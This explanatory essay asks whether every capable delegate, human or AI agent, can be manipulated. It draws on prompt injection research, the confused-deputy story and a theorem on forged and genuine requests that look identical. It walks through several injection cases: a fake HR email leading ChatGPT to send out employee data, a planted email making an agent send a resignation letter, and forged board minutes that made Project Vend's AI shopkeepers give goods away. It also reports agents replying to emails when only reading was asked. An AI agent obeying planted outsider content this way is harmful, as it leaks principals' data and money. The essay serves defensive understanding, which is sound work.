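# Whether every capable delegate, human or AI, can be manipulated

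## What it means to manipulate a delegate

A delegate is a person or an AI system that acts on behalf of another person or organisation, called the principal, and uses judgement in doing so. Lawyers, purchasing clerks and executive assistants are delegates. So are AI agents, which are language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) that can also take actions such as sending email, browsing the web or running code. Most delegates deal with outsiders, people who have business with the principal but no right to give the delegate orders.

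Suppose an assistant, either a person or an AI agent, runs a manager's inbox and can answer messages, share company files and pay invoices. The manager is the principal, and nearly everyone who writes in is an outsider, including suppliers, job applicants, people from other departments and occasionally a thief. The assistant has to read what they send and act on much of it to do the job. For example, when a supplier writes with new bank details, the assistant sends the next payment to the new account. The manager took on an assistant to avoid reading each of these messages personally.

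Thieves exploit delegation through business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses by email as an executive or a supplier and gets someone to send money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put losses for 2025 at $3 billion, second only to investment fraud, and most of the money went by wire transfer, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

AI developers distinguish the same roles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, reserves the word "principals" for those on whose behalf Claude acts and whose instructions it should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and the users. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information and decide what to do about them in light of what its principals want. A sensible human assistant does roughly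 the same. Outsiders still have plenty of influence, because the manager wants bills paid and information about which bills are due mostly comes from outside.

### What counts as manipulation

Someone manipulates a delegate by telling or showing it things that lead it to act against its principal's wishes, without breaking into its systems. The principal's wishes here are what the principal would want if they knew the facts.

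Philosophers use the word more widely and disagree on what it covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. In these accounts, the fault lies in what the manipulator does to the target's own thinking or will. For a delegate, the test is instead how the influence affects the principal, since an assistant can reason flawlessly from a forged purchase order and still send the manager's money to a thief.

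Honest persuasion differs from manipulation because it leaves the assistant with an accurate understanding of the situation. When a supplier points to the contract and shows that an invoice is overdue, that changes what the assistant does, and the manager would be glad of it.

A delegate's own mistakes are harder to separate from manipulation, at least in the statistics. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of business emails and gave them to an AI email assistant whose user had asked only for reading tasks, such as a summary. The two emails in a pair differed in one clause. In one version the sender claimed that the assistant already had authority to act; in the other the sender made an ordinary request or remarked that an automatic reply would be fine. An assistant running on Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, wrongly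 replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. The false claim therefore added about four percentage points, and the rest was the assistant overstepping its instructions with little encouragement. A test without the plain versions would have counted the whole 54% as successful manipulation.

Disloyalty is different from manipulation. An assistant who knowingly pays a friend's fake invoice is disloyal, and employers have long used audits and dismissal to deal with that. Those remedies do much less when an assistant is loyal but has the facts wrong. Threats and bribes are near the border between manipulation and disloyalty. A clerk who refunds an abusive customer out of fear knows the refund is not owed but gains nothing by it, so it makes sense to call that manipulation by pressure. Taking a bribe is disloyalty, because the clerk acts against the employer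 for personal gain.

A technical break-in needs no delegate, as when a thief guesses the password to the payment system and logs in. Real attacks often combine manipulation with a break-in. For example, a thief sends a message that tricks the assistant into typing the password into a fake page, then uses the password to log in. An attacker can also hide text on a web page where people cannot see it but an AI agent will read it, as Fortune (2025) describes. This is manipulation, although it looks technical, because the text does nothing until the agent reads it and acts on it.

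### Two hard cases

A manipulator can manipulate someone without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example. John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she also had a date with Valentino the night before. On the traditional definition she has not lied, because she believes what she said. This is called paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression.

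A software vendor writes to a manager's assistant that he and the manager discussed the renewal on Tuesday, and attaches an invoice. They did discuss it, but the manager turned it down. If the assistant pays, the vendor has manipulated the assistant, because what he said got him a payment the manager did not want to make. The definition rightly does not require a false statement, since the manager loses the money either way. An assistant who checked the manager's calendar would have found the meeting and felt reassured.

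The other hard case comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. Someone emails the assistant to ask for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. Paying is the assistant's job if the head did approve it, but if not, the sender has used the same words to manipulate the assistant. A defence that stopped the assistant from relying on any outside content would prevent the fraud but also turn away every employee with a genuine approval. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make the same point about commands. An order to delete a particular file can be routine tidying or sabotage, depending on who gave it and why.

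The request was wrong even though the company does pay travel refunds, because the manager wanted the assistant to pay only those the department head had approved, and the employee lied about the approval. If the employee had sincerely but wrongly believed that the refund was approved, the company would have lost the same sum through an honest mistake. The two cases differ in the employee's intent, which the assistant cannot see.

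Inspecting the text alone therefore cannot settle whether a message is manipulative. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took pairs of emails, one with a false claim of authority and one without, and ran them through two filters that Meta built to detect attacks on language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds apart. The test was not very fair to the filters, because they are trained to spot crude phrases that these emails did not contain. But the fraudulent emails an office receives may not contain those phrases either.

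Their own account of what these attacks have in common is more useful. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which the proper sharing of information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may be shared. Many attacks on AI agents, they argue, give the agent false information about one of these factors that would make the action proper if it were true. The forged approval supplies the false information directly, whereas the vendor with the Tuesday meeting lets the assistant infer it.

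### Social engineering, phishing and prompt injection

Security specialists had names for the manipulation of human delegates long before AI agents existed. Social engineering is the manipulation of people to obtain access, money or information. In the *social engineering* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, the narrower definitions cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password, while a broader one also includes fraud and unauthorised access achieved by winning the victim's trust. Phishing is social engineering through a message made to look as if it comes from a trusted source, such as an email to the assistant under the finance director's name. NIST's *phishing* entry similarly describes a fraudster posing as a legitimate business or a reputable person. The lure is the story used in the message to get a response, for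 example that a confidential deal will collapse unless a deposit goes out by noon.

Prompt injection is the counterpart for AI. A prompt is the text a language model receives and responds to. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text in the material an AI system reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls this a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, and one of its examples resembles the running example here. A user asks an agent to deal with the overnight email, and one message contains misinformation that leads the agent to look for bank statements in the inbox and send them to the attacker.

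Specialists distinguish direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the person using the system types the malicious text. An employee might tell the company's AI assistant a story to get it past the company's rules, so that it acts against the wishes of the company, its principal. In indirect injection, the text arrives inside something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026) defines an indirect injection as an instruction in outside content that influences the agent although its source has no legitimate authority to direct it. The term goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023). Until then, prompt injection had mostly meant people tampering with their own chatbot sessions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches text from elsewhere, an attacker can plant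 instructions in that text without using the chatbot.

Some instructions in emails are legitimate. If the manager forwards a document with a list of things to do, the assistant should do them. Siu and colleagues therefore call something an indirect injection only when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. For the inbox assistant, indirect injection matters most, because its job is to read strangers' email.

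### The confused deputy

People who write about AI agents often return to an older computer security story about borrowed authority. In *The Confused Deputy*, the programmer Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and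 the billing records were lost.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy argued that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to keep them apart. Banning it from writing to other directories would have blocked useful work, and protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Each new restriction broke some legitimate program, until the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have had no token for it to give the compiler.

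The inbox assistant is in a similar position. It holds the manager's power to pay and to share files, and it takes account numbers and addresses from strangers. But the compiler exercised no judgement and nobody deceived it; it ran as its programmers had written it. The assistant has to work out whether the manager would want this invoice paid, even though it has a token that permits it to pay invoices.

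### From crude commands to office email

The first injections against AI agents were less subtle. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to include orders for any AI that visited the page, and models that had never seen such tricks in training often obeyed. A human assistant would take such a line for vandalism. As models became harder to fool this way, attackers began to use con artists' techniques.

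OpenAI published a 2025 example of an attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers had reported to the company. The attack was an email written as a friendly follow-up to a meeting about a reorganisation, with a short list of human-resources tasks. One task was to find an employee's name and address in the inbox. Further down, the sender claimed that the reader's AI assistant was authorised to send these details to an outside system, described as part of a compliance process. The attack worked half the time in testing.

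The figure of half is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, for one email against one 2025 system, so it does not estimate how often agents fall for such messages in general. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts. The user in the test also made a broad request, asking ChatGPT to go through the day's email thoroughly and check every source that might bear on the process for new employees. That comes close to inviting the agent to trust human-resources email, and OpenAI advises users against very broad instructions for this reason.

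The email's sender invented a meeting and an authorisation and gave the destination a respectable name, much as a fraudster would with a human clerk, but never told the agent to disregard the user. Only the passage about the AI assistant's permissions would have seemed odd to a clerk. OpenAI reports that filters usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting one means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

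OpenAI addresses manipulation by treating the agent like a customer-service employee who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the employee, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", as Fortune reported, yet it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human can. Must any delegate capable enough to do its job remain open to manipulation, or is that a weakness of human minds and present language models that a better AI agent could avoid?

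## The argument that anyone who can follow instructions can be fooled

The argument that every capable delegate must remain open to manipulation has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A useful delegate acts on what other people tell it.
2. Some of what outsiders tell it rightly changes what it should do.
3. An outsider can imitate the messages that rightly change what it does.
4. The delegate cannot check every such message.
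5. Therefore some message will make the delegate act against its principal's wishes.

*Silent Egress* (2026), which tested attacks that make an AI agent leak data, gives a shorter and cruder version of the argument. It argues that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out an attacker's instructions exactly as written. That is true only of a model that obeys anyone who gives it instructions. An assistant who followed the manager's instructions perfectly would ignore the thief's. The longer version is harder to dismiss because the thief doesn't need to give any orders. He supplies a false fact, and the assistant acts on it while trying to serve the manager.

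### Objections and replies

The argument does not apply to the many useful delegates who never read anything from outsiders. A bookkeeper can reconcile the company's own ledgers this way, and an AI agent can sort the manager's files. But much of the work people want to delegate requires dealing with the outside world. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's web-browsing agent, lists emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages among the places where the agent may encounter an attacker's text. Cutting off these sources would make the agent safer mainly by making it do less. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an account of training one model to attack others, acknowledges that a model that does less is harder to attack, but does not count this as useful robustness.

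A stricter delegate might accept information from outsiders but give them no authority. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that stay close to the user's task, adopts this rule: outside content can inform and guide the work, but instructions in it cannot authorise a departure from what the user asked. The rule stops a thief who writes "send me the payroll file", but not one who writes that a supplier has changed banks. The manager has told the assistant to pay that supplier, so the assistant stays on task when it uses the account number in the email. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, calls this content-only manipulation, because the agent takes the same actions with different details. Some developers restrict in advance which actions an agent may take. That would block the payroll request, but an approved payment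 to the supplier would still go to the thief if the agent took the account number from the email.

Cryptography can make some messages practically impossible to imitate. In a digital signature scheme, the supplier signs messages with a private key and publishes another key that anyone can use to check the signatures. A thief with only the public key cannot sign a false invoice, so if every supplier signed, the assistant could discard any invoice without a valid signature. But a signature shows only whose key signed a message, not whether the message is true or whether the manager would want to act on it. The vendor who mentioned his Tuesday meeting with the manager would gladly sign his email, and a thief who had stolen a supplier's key could sign too. The assistant also has no key on file for people the manager wants to hear from who are writing for the first time, such as job applicants.

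Familiarity is a more ordinary obstacle for impostors, since an assistant who has worked with the same people for years knows what they usually ask for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested its effect by telling AI agents that a particular person could ask for certain kinds of help, then having that person ask for something outside those limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests with no record of earlier dealings, but 7.0% after seeing the same person make legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved less, from 32.2% and 36.2% to about 24% each. The test included no attackers, however, and an attacker who arrives early can shape what an agent treats as normal.

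The same researchers also had a model write deceptive emails and revise them after each failure. Its most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in a forwarded thread. In one case Claude flagged the plain version of an email as a prompt injection, but when a later version included a forged quotation, Claude took the quotation for something the user had really said.

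The premise about checking is the weakest, because the assistant does not need to check everything. It can trust a hundred newsletters and make phone calls only to verify messages that would move money or release files. OpenAI designed its browser agent to ask for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent endless new situations, while each way of checking covers only some of them. For example, a call to the supplier settles whether the bank details are right, but the assistant would need another way to check a claim that an important client has been waiting since Monday and will leave unless someone confirms a meeting.

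That reply works for open-ended jobs but is much weaker where only a few actions can do harm and each has its own check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that whether an undetectable forgery always exists depends on the available checks and how the agent is deployed. An assistant who only paid invoices could probably phone to confirm every new account number.

Even if all four premises hold, the assistant could refuse every request it cannot check. It would then turn away genuine requests along with forged ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove this trade-off formally. The conclusion should therefore be that some message will make the delegate act wrongly unless the delegate also turns away people its principal wanted it to help. The argument does not show that anyone will ever find that message.

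### A vending machine, a rulebook and a telephone

Nobody can persuade an ordinary vending machine, because it exercises no judgement. A customer who claims to be the managing director pays the same as everyone else. Someone might fool the coin slot with a metal disc, so even here an outsider can imitate an input that the machine acts on, but the thief gets only one drink. The same lack of judgement means that the machine is not a delegate. It cannot take a special order or lower the price of something nobody buys.

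Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which a modified version of its Claude model, named Claudius, ran small shops in the company's offices. Claudius later ran one in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal. In a Journal article republished by To Vima, Joanna Stern recounts that a colleague accused Claudius of breaking a clearly fake company rule and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut all prices to zero. Anthropic then brought in a newer model and an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise it. Another journalist produced forged board minutes that suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Both AI agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

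The Journal's Claudius had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers the public, so the episode is weak evidence about how easily a well-defended agent would give in. Still, a shopkeeper has to accept real changes in company policy, and the journalists exploited that. Anthropic suspects that training was also to blame, because a model trained to be helpful made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A developer could change that training without making the agent unable to run a shop.

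A clerk with a fixed rulebook comes closer to an ordinary office job. Suppose the clerk pays an invoice only if it has a valid order number, matches the amount ordered and names the bank account on file. Flattery, urgency and invented approvals achieve nothing, because no rule mentions them. A dishonest supplier can still bill the right amount for goods it never shipped. Honest suppliers also change banks, and whoever updates the account on file is acting on an outsider's word, so the rulebook has moved the judgement from the clerk to that person. The company still gains, because it can have one careful person handle account changes instead of relying on everyone who pays bills. Procedures also helped Claudius, whose prices and delivery estimates became more realistic once Anthropic had it check them with its research tools before answering a customer.

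A third kind of delegate phones the principal about everything. An assistant who does this can no longer misjudge what the manager wants, but the manager spends the day answering calls about matters the assistant was supposed to handle. The thief can also fool the manager instead, as happens if the assistant reads out a supplier's new bank details and the manager says yes.

People who approve one request after another may also stop looking closely. Something similar happened in Anthropic's shops. Seymour Cash was there partly to stop Claudius from giving things away. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so a human manager might have done better.

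### Five meanings of "irreducible"

Manipulation is irreducible if nobody can bring it to zero without making the delegate useless for its job. People who use the word may have any of five claims in mind:

- Some deceptive input always exists. At least one possible message would make the assistant pay a thief.
- Attackers can find such an input at a price they are willing to pay.
- The error rate has a floor above zero. However good the assistant becomes, it will fall for some minimum share of the attempts it faces.
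- The error rate cannot fall below the human one.
- Nobody can contain the losses. When the assistant makes a mistake, the manager may lose everything.

The argument about delegates supports only the claim that a deceptive input exists, and the other four do not follow from it.

Computer security depends on things that exist but nobody can find. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short string, which people use to check that nobody has altered the file. There are more possible files than strings, so some files must share a string, and an attacker who found two such files could swap one for the other undetected. Finding a pair by brute force would take roughly 2<sup>128</sup> attempts for a good function with strings of 256 binary digits, far more than any computer can make. Cryptographers have broken some older hash functions, so a search that was once infeasible can become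 feasible.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg, Jha and colleagues proved that the same gap can exist for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. They started with a classifier that makes mistakes on a small share α of ordinary inputs, which an attacker can raise to a much larger share β by slightly altering the inputs. They attached a short digital signature to each genuine input and had the classifier reject any input whose signature did not match. Altered inputs that fool the new classifier still exist, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could find them with probability of about β by trying every possible signature. An attacker with realistic computing power cannot forge signatures, so the error rate stays at or below α.

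The result can hold even when the classifier cannot reject suspicious inputs. Garg and colleagues constructed a case in which it must always choose between two labels. Attackers with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time, no better than chance, while attackers with realistic computing power have almost no effect.

Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions and concern problems designed for the proof. They show that a deceptive input can exist even when finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. Office email may be different, since a plausible lie about a supplier's bank takes almost no effort to write. Whether attackers can afford to fool a particular assistant has to be tested by experiment, and the answer depends on how much they stand to gain, since a thief will not spend $10,000 searching for a message that wins a $500 refund.

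Finding a message that works also doesn't establish a minimum error rate, because a developer can train the agent against it. In one class of attacks on OpenAI's models, the attacker inserts text that imitates the model's own reasoning. OpenAI reports that the success rate of these attacks reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 and is below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The next model may do better, so neither figure is a minimum. To establish one, someone would have to explain why no improvement could lower the rate further. One such explanation is that a forged request may match a genuine one in everything the assistant can see or check.

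An assistant whose error rate can never reach zero could still be much harder to fool than a person. Suppose, for illustration, that the best possible assistant would pay one forged invoice in a thousand, while a good human clerk pays one in fifty. The assistant would be fooled a twentieth as often as the clerk.

Losses depend on what the assistant can do as well as on how often it goes wrong. An assistant who falls for one lie in ten but can refund only $50 at a time may cost the manager less than one who falls for one in a thousand and can empty the company's account. But the limits have to be well chosen. OpenAI used its attacking model, GPT-Red, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allowed, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for the same amount, and cancelled another customer's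 order. The agent stayed within the minimum price, but that minimum was too low to prevent a loss.

### OpenAI's two statements

In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve it. In March 2026, it expressed confidence in a maximally intelligent model, which seems to conflict with that doubt.

The December statement accompanied a security update for the browser agent. OpenAI had trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections against the agent. The model could try an attack in a simulator, read how the agent had reasoned and acted, and revise the attack before using it. In one attack, it planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated it as authoritative and sent the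 letter.

OpenAI trained the agent against attacks of this kind and hopes to make them "increasingly difficult and costly", which implies that it expects some attacks will always work. It wants users eventually to trust the agent as they would a highly competent, security-conscious colleague, though even such a colleague can occasionally be wrong.

The March statement is about whether AI can do better than people, so it does not contradict the December statement. A model could resist manipulation better than every human clerk and still sometimes be fooled. OpenAI added that a model this resistant would not always be feasible or cost-effective, depending on the application. This is a forecast about a model that does not exist yet, and OpenAI offered no evidence for it. OpenAI's advice to limit an AI agent the way an employer limits a customer-service employee does not depend on the forecast.

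Progress since then has been fast. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was failing on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss in its general abilities. However, OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often. A month earlier, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, had still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

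### Whether intelligence makes the problem worse

A broader idea, called the influence conjecture in online discussions of AI safety, is that openness to influence is a basic part of any intelligence. If so, any AI system that people build can be influenced into doing harm. The evidence is that people and animals are open to influence, that salespeople make a living from it, and that ordinary persuasion also works on language models.

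People, animals and language models are a thin sample, because people and animals share an evolutionary history and language models learn from human writing. The conjecture also doesn't clearly distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. An assistant that changes course when told the truth may not do so when told a lie. The argument also needs the premise that a lie can look like the truth, which depends on what the assistant can check, however intelligent it is. People who find the conjecture convincing still recommend making harmful influence as difficult as possible and limiting the damage when it succeeds. This advice would be pointless if nobody could make manipulation harder or reduce the harm it does.

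A more specific argument is that skill at following instructions makes prompt injection easier. A guessing game illustrates this. The player asks a chatbot to think of a number between one and five, then sends a single message containing a guess, an invented reply from the chatbot saying the guess is wrong, another guess, an invented reply saying it is right, and a question about whether the player has won. ChatGPT said yes in 2023, and newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude still did in November 2025. Developers put special markers around each message so the model can tell who wrote what. But the models are good enough at recognising conversations to accept one in a different format, and their training to be helpful encourages them to go along with it.

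The game is harmless, and a person might play along too. An early version of ChatGPT refused when someone tried the same trick to get terrible legal advice from it. The general point is still plausible, because an agent that could not pick up instructions from unfamiliar text would be much less useful. Security researcher Charlie Eriksen says in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that one could even call the weakness a feature rather than a bug.

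Some experiments support the argument. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) planted instructions in texts that language models were supposed to turn into study questions and answers. When a planted instruction conflicted with the assigned task, the smallest of three Qwen3 models followed it instead 26% of the time, the middle one 74% and the largest 95%. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama models that had no special defences, and attacks succeeded most often against the strongest model on every benchmark.

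The pattern disappears across a wider range of models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public competition, compared attack success with scores on a difficult science test. More capable models were slightly harder to fool, but the relationship was weak and could easily have been due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Model family and training recipe appeared to matter more. *INFUSE* (2026) found no consistent trend either. Attacks compromised 26.3% of GPT-5's runs, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano.

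*BASIS* (2026) helps to explain the mixed results. It varied the standing instructions that tell a model how to treat the text it is working on. When these were weak, larger models could still follow commands hidden in the text. When they clearly marked the limits of the task, larger models' skill at following instructions tended to help them stay within those limits. Training can have a similar effect. In *Meta-SecAlign*, defensive training lowered the attack success rate for all three Llama models. Skill at following instructions makes a model vulnerable when it has not learned whose instructions to follow, and developers can teach it more about that without making it worse at its job.

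### Whether the comparison with scams is fair

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects the comparison between prompt injection and scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, misplaced trust and time pressure. Prompt injection, it argues, exploits a technical fault in language models, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Companies can train people to recognise scams, but only the developer can repair the model. The comparison therefore shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

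The resignation letter supports this objection. A human assistant who was asked to write an out-of-office reply and found an email ordering a resignation would at least have asked the manager about it. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* contrasts language models with fast-food workers, who would not hand over the cash drawer just because a customer told them to ignore their instructions. In it, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan say that nobody yet knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. After the update, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's agent noticed the resignation email and asked the user what to do. So OpenAI could fix at least this instance of the fault without redesigning language models.

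The objection is weaker in the case of the employee who falsely claims that the department head has approved a travel refund. A human clerk and an AI agent face the same difficulty, and neither can resolve it by getting better at telling instructions from information. They have to ask the department head or check for the approval in a record the employee cannot alter.

OpenAI asks users to share the work of defence. It warns them against giving broad instructions and advises them to stay logged out of websites where possible and to read confirmation requests carefully. It also trains its models against attacks and builds safeguards around them. But The Decoder's point about responsibility holds whether or not the fault is technical, because OpenAI decides what its agent may do without asking. It can withhold the power to send money or resign from a job even if no one ever finds a complete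 cure for prompt injection.

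## When a genuine request and a forged one look the same

An assistant that cannot find out whether the department head approved a travel refund has to treat an honest employee and a liar alike. In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian formalized this observation as a theorem. The proof is a few lines long and applies whether the assistant is a person or an AI agent.

### The theorem

The theorem is about states of the world, where a state includes every fact about a situation, even those the assistant cannot see, such as whether the head approved the refund. In any state, an action is either appropriate or inappropriate. Paying is appropriate if the head approved the refund and inappropriate otherwise, whatever the assistant believes.

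The assistant bases its decision on an observation. The verified part of the observation is what the assistant's checks have established, for example that the email came from a current employee's account. The unverified part is everything else, including the claim about the head. The observation also includes earlier messages, the assistant's memory and the results of database searches. How much of it the assistant can verify depends on which checks it has and how much time and money it may spend on them.

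A policy assigns each possible observation a probability that the assistant will act on it. A probability of 1 means it always pays, 0 means it never pays, and 0.3 means it pays three times in ten. The theorem covers policies that randomise, so a delegate cannot avoid its conclusion by being unpredictable.

Now compare two states. In the first, the head approved the refund, so the assistant should pay. In the second, the head did not, and a liar has produced the same email by changing only things an attacker can control, without contradicting anything the assistant has verified. The assistant's observation is identical in both. The proof then runs as follows:

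1. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant pays when it makes this observation.
2. In the second state it makes this observation, so it obeys the forgery with probability *p*.
3. In the first state it makes the same observation, so it blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*.
4. The two error probabilities add up to *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

If a genuine email and a forged one look the same, an assistant is equally likely to obey either. At least one of the two errors, obeying the forgery or blocking the genuine request, therefore has a probability of one half or more. An assistant that never randomises either obeys every such forgery or blocks every such genuine request. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because both emails contain the same details.

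The theorem concerns a single pair of states and does not address how often either occurs, so the one half is not an error rate. If one employee a year lies about an approval, an assistant that pays every refund will be wrong once a year.

### When the theorem applies

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the delegate can verify, what the attacker can control and which standard decides whether an action is appropriate. Verification can remove a pair. For example, if the assistant can look up approvals in a record that only department heads can edit, the record will show an approval only if one was given, and the theorem no longer applies to that refund.

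A corollary covers a delegate that can choose among several sets of checks. Assuming every set leaves at least one genuine request that looks the same as a forged one, no choice avoids the trade-off. The two researchers expect these ambiguities to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but that is a prediction about how companies will use agents and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

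A message's claim about its origin does not count as verification. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares such a claim to an email header, which an attacker can forge. In its tests, a realistic forged label raised the share of attacks that Claude failed to refuse from 13% to 52%, although Claude had instructions to distrust incoming content. The result does not apply to signed messages, because a forged label fails when the receiver can verify the source.

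Even a real approval may rest on a false claim. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) analyses groups of AI agents that need cryptographic proof of authorisation before they take a protected action. If the signers are honest and their keys are independent, a group of conspirators below a certain size cannot fabricate a valid proof, but a valid proof is not evidence that the underlying claim is true. The department head may have approved a refund for a trip that the employee never took. The approval would look the same as one for a real trip, so the assistant would need a different check, such as a call to the hotel.

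### A thousand payment requests

In an invented example of this trade-off, the assistant receives 1,000 payment requests in a year that cite the manager's approval, and 10 of them are forged. Paying a forged request costs $50,000, while refusing a genuine one costs $100 in delay and apologies. The assistant can check a request for $20. The check catches nine in ten forgeries and never stops a genuine request.

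| What the assistant does | Forgeries paid | Genuine requests refused | Spent on checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everything | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Refuses everything | $0 | $99,000 | $0 | $99,000 |
| Tosses a coin each time | $250,000 | $49,500 | $0 | $299,500 |
| Checks everything, pays what passes | $50,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $70,000 |

The cost of the coin toss is exactly halfway between the cost of paying every request and the cost of refusing every request. Any other random mix of the two also falls between them, so an assistant that cannot tell the requests apart does best by always choosing the cheaper option.

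Whether it is cheaper to pay every request or refuse every request depends on how common forgeries are. If a share *f* of requests are forged, paying costs an average of $50,000 × *f* per request and refusing costs $100 × (1 − *f*). The two are equal when *f* is about 0.2%, or one request in 500. Forgeries are five times as common as that in the example, so refusing everything costs less, even though 99% of the requests are genuine. The result also depends on the cost of a wrongful refusal. If each one cost $1,000, refusing everything would cost $990,000, which is more than paying every request would.

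The check is the cheapest of the three options when forgeries make up between about one in 2,250 and one in 64 requests. If forgeries are rarer, spending $20 to check every request costs more than the fraud it prevents. If they are more common, so many get past the check that the company would be better off refusing every request.

Without a check, the assistant's probability of paying a forged request and its probability of refusing a genuine one add up to 1 whatever it does. With the check, it pays one forgery in ten and refuses no genuine requests, so the two add up to 0.1. The check costs the company $20,000 and reduces the number of forgeries the assistant can't tell from genuine requests from ten to one. The theorem still applies to that one, because it looks exactly like the 990 genuine requests that pass.

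The example assumes a fixed number of forgeries, but real thieves would send more to an assistant known to pay everything, and few would bother with one known to refuse everything.

### A better detector or a stricter threshold

Most messages fall somewhere between obviously genuine and impossible to tell from a forgery. Psychologists describe such decisions with signal detection theory, which they developed to study how people notice faint sights and sounds. *Beyond detection rate* includes a short introduction to the theory, in which an observer decides whether a signal is present and says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For the assistant, the signal is a forgery, so paying a forged request is a miss and refusing a genuine one is a false alarm.

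The assistant can catch more forgeries in two ways. It can refuse at a lower level of suspicion, but then it will also refuse more genuine requests. Or it can get better at telling forged requests from genuine ones, which reduces one kind of error without increasing the other. The theorem describes a genuine request and a forged one that the assistant can't tell apart at all, so it can only adjust how much suspicion it needs before refusing.

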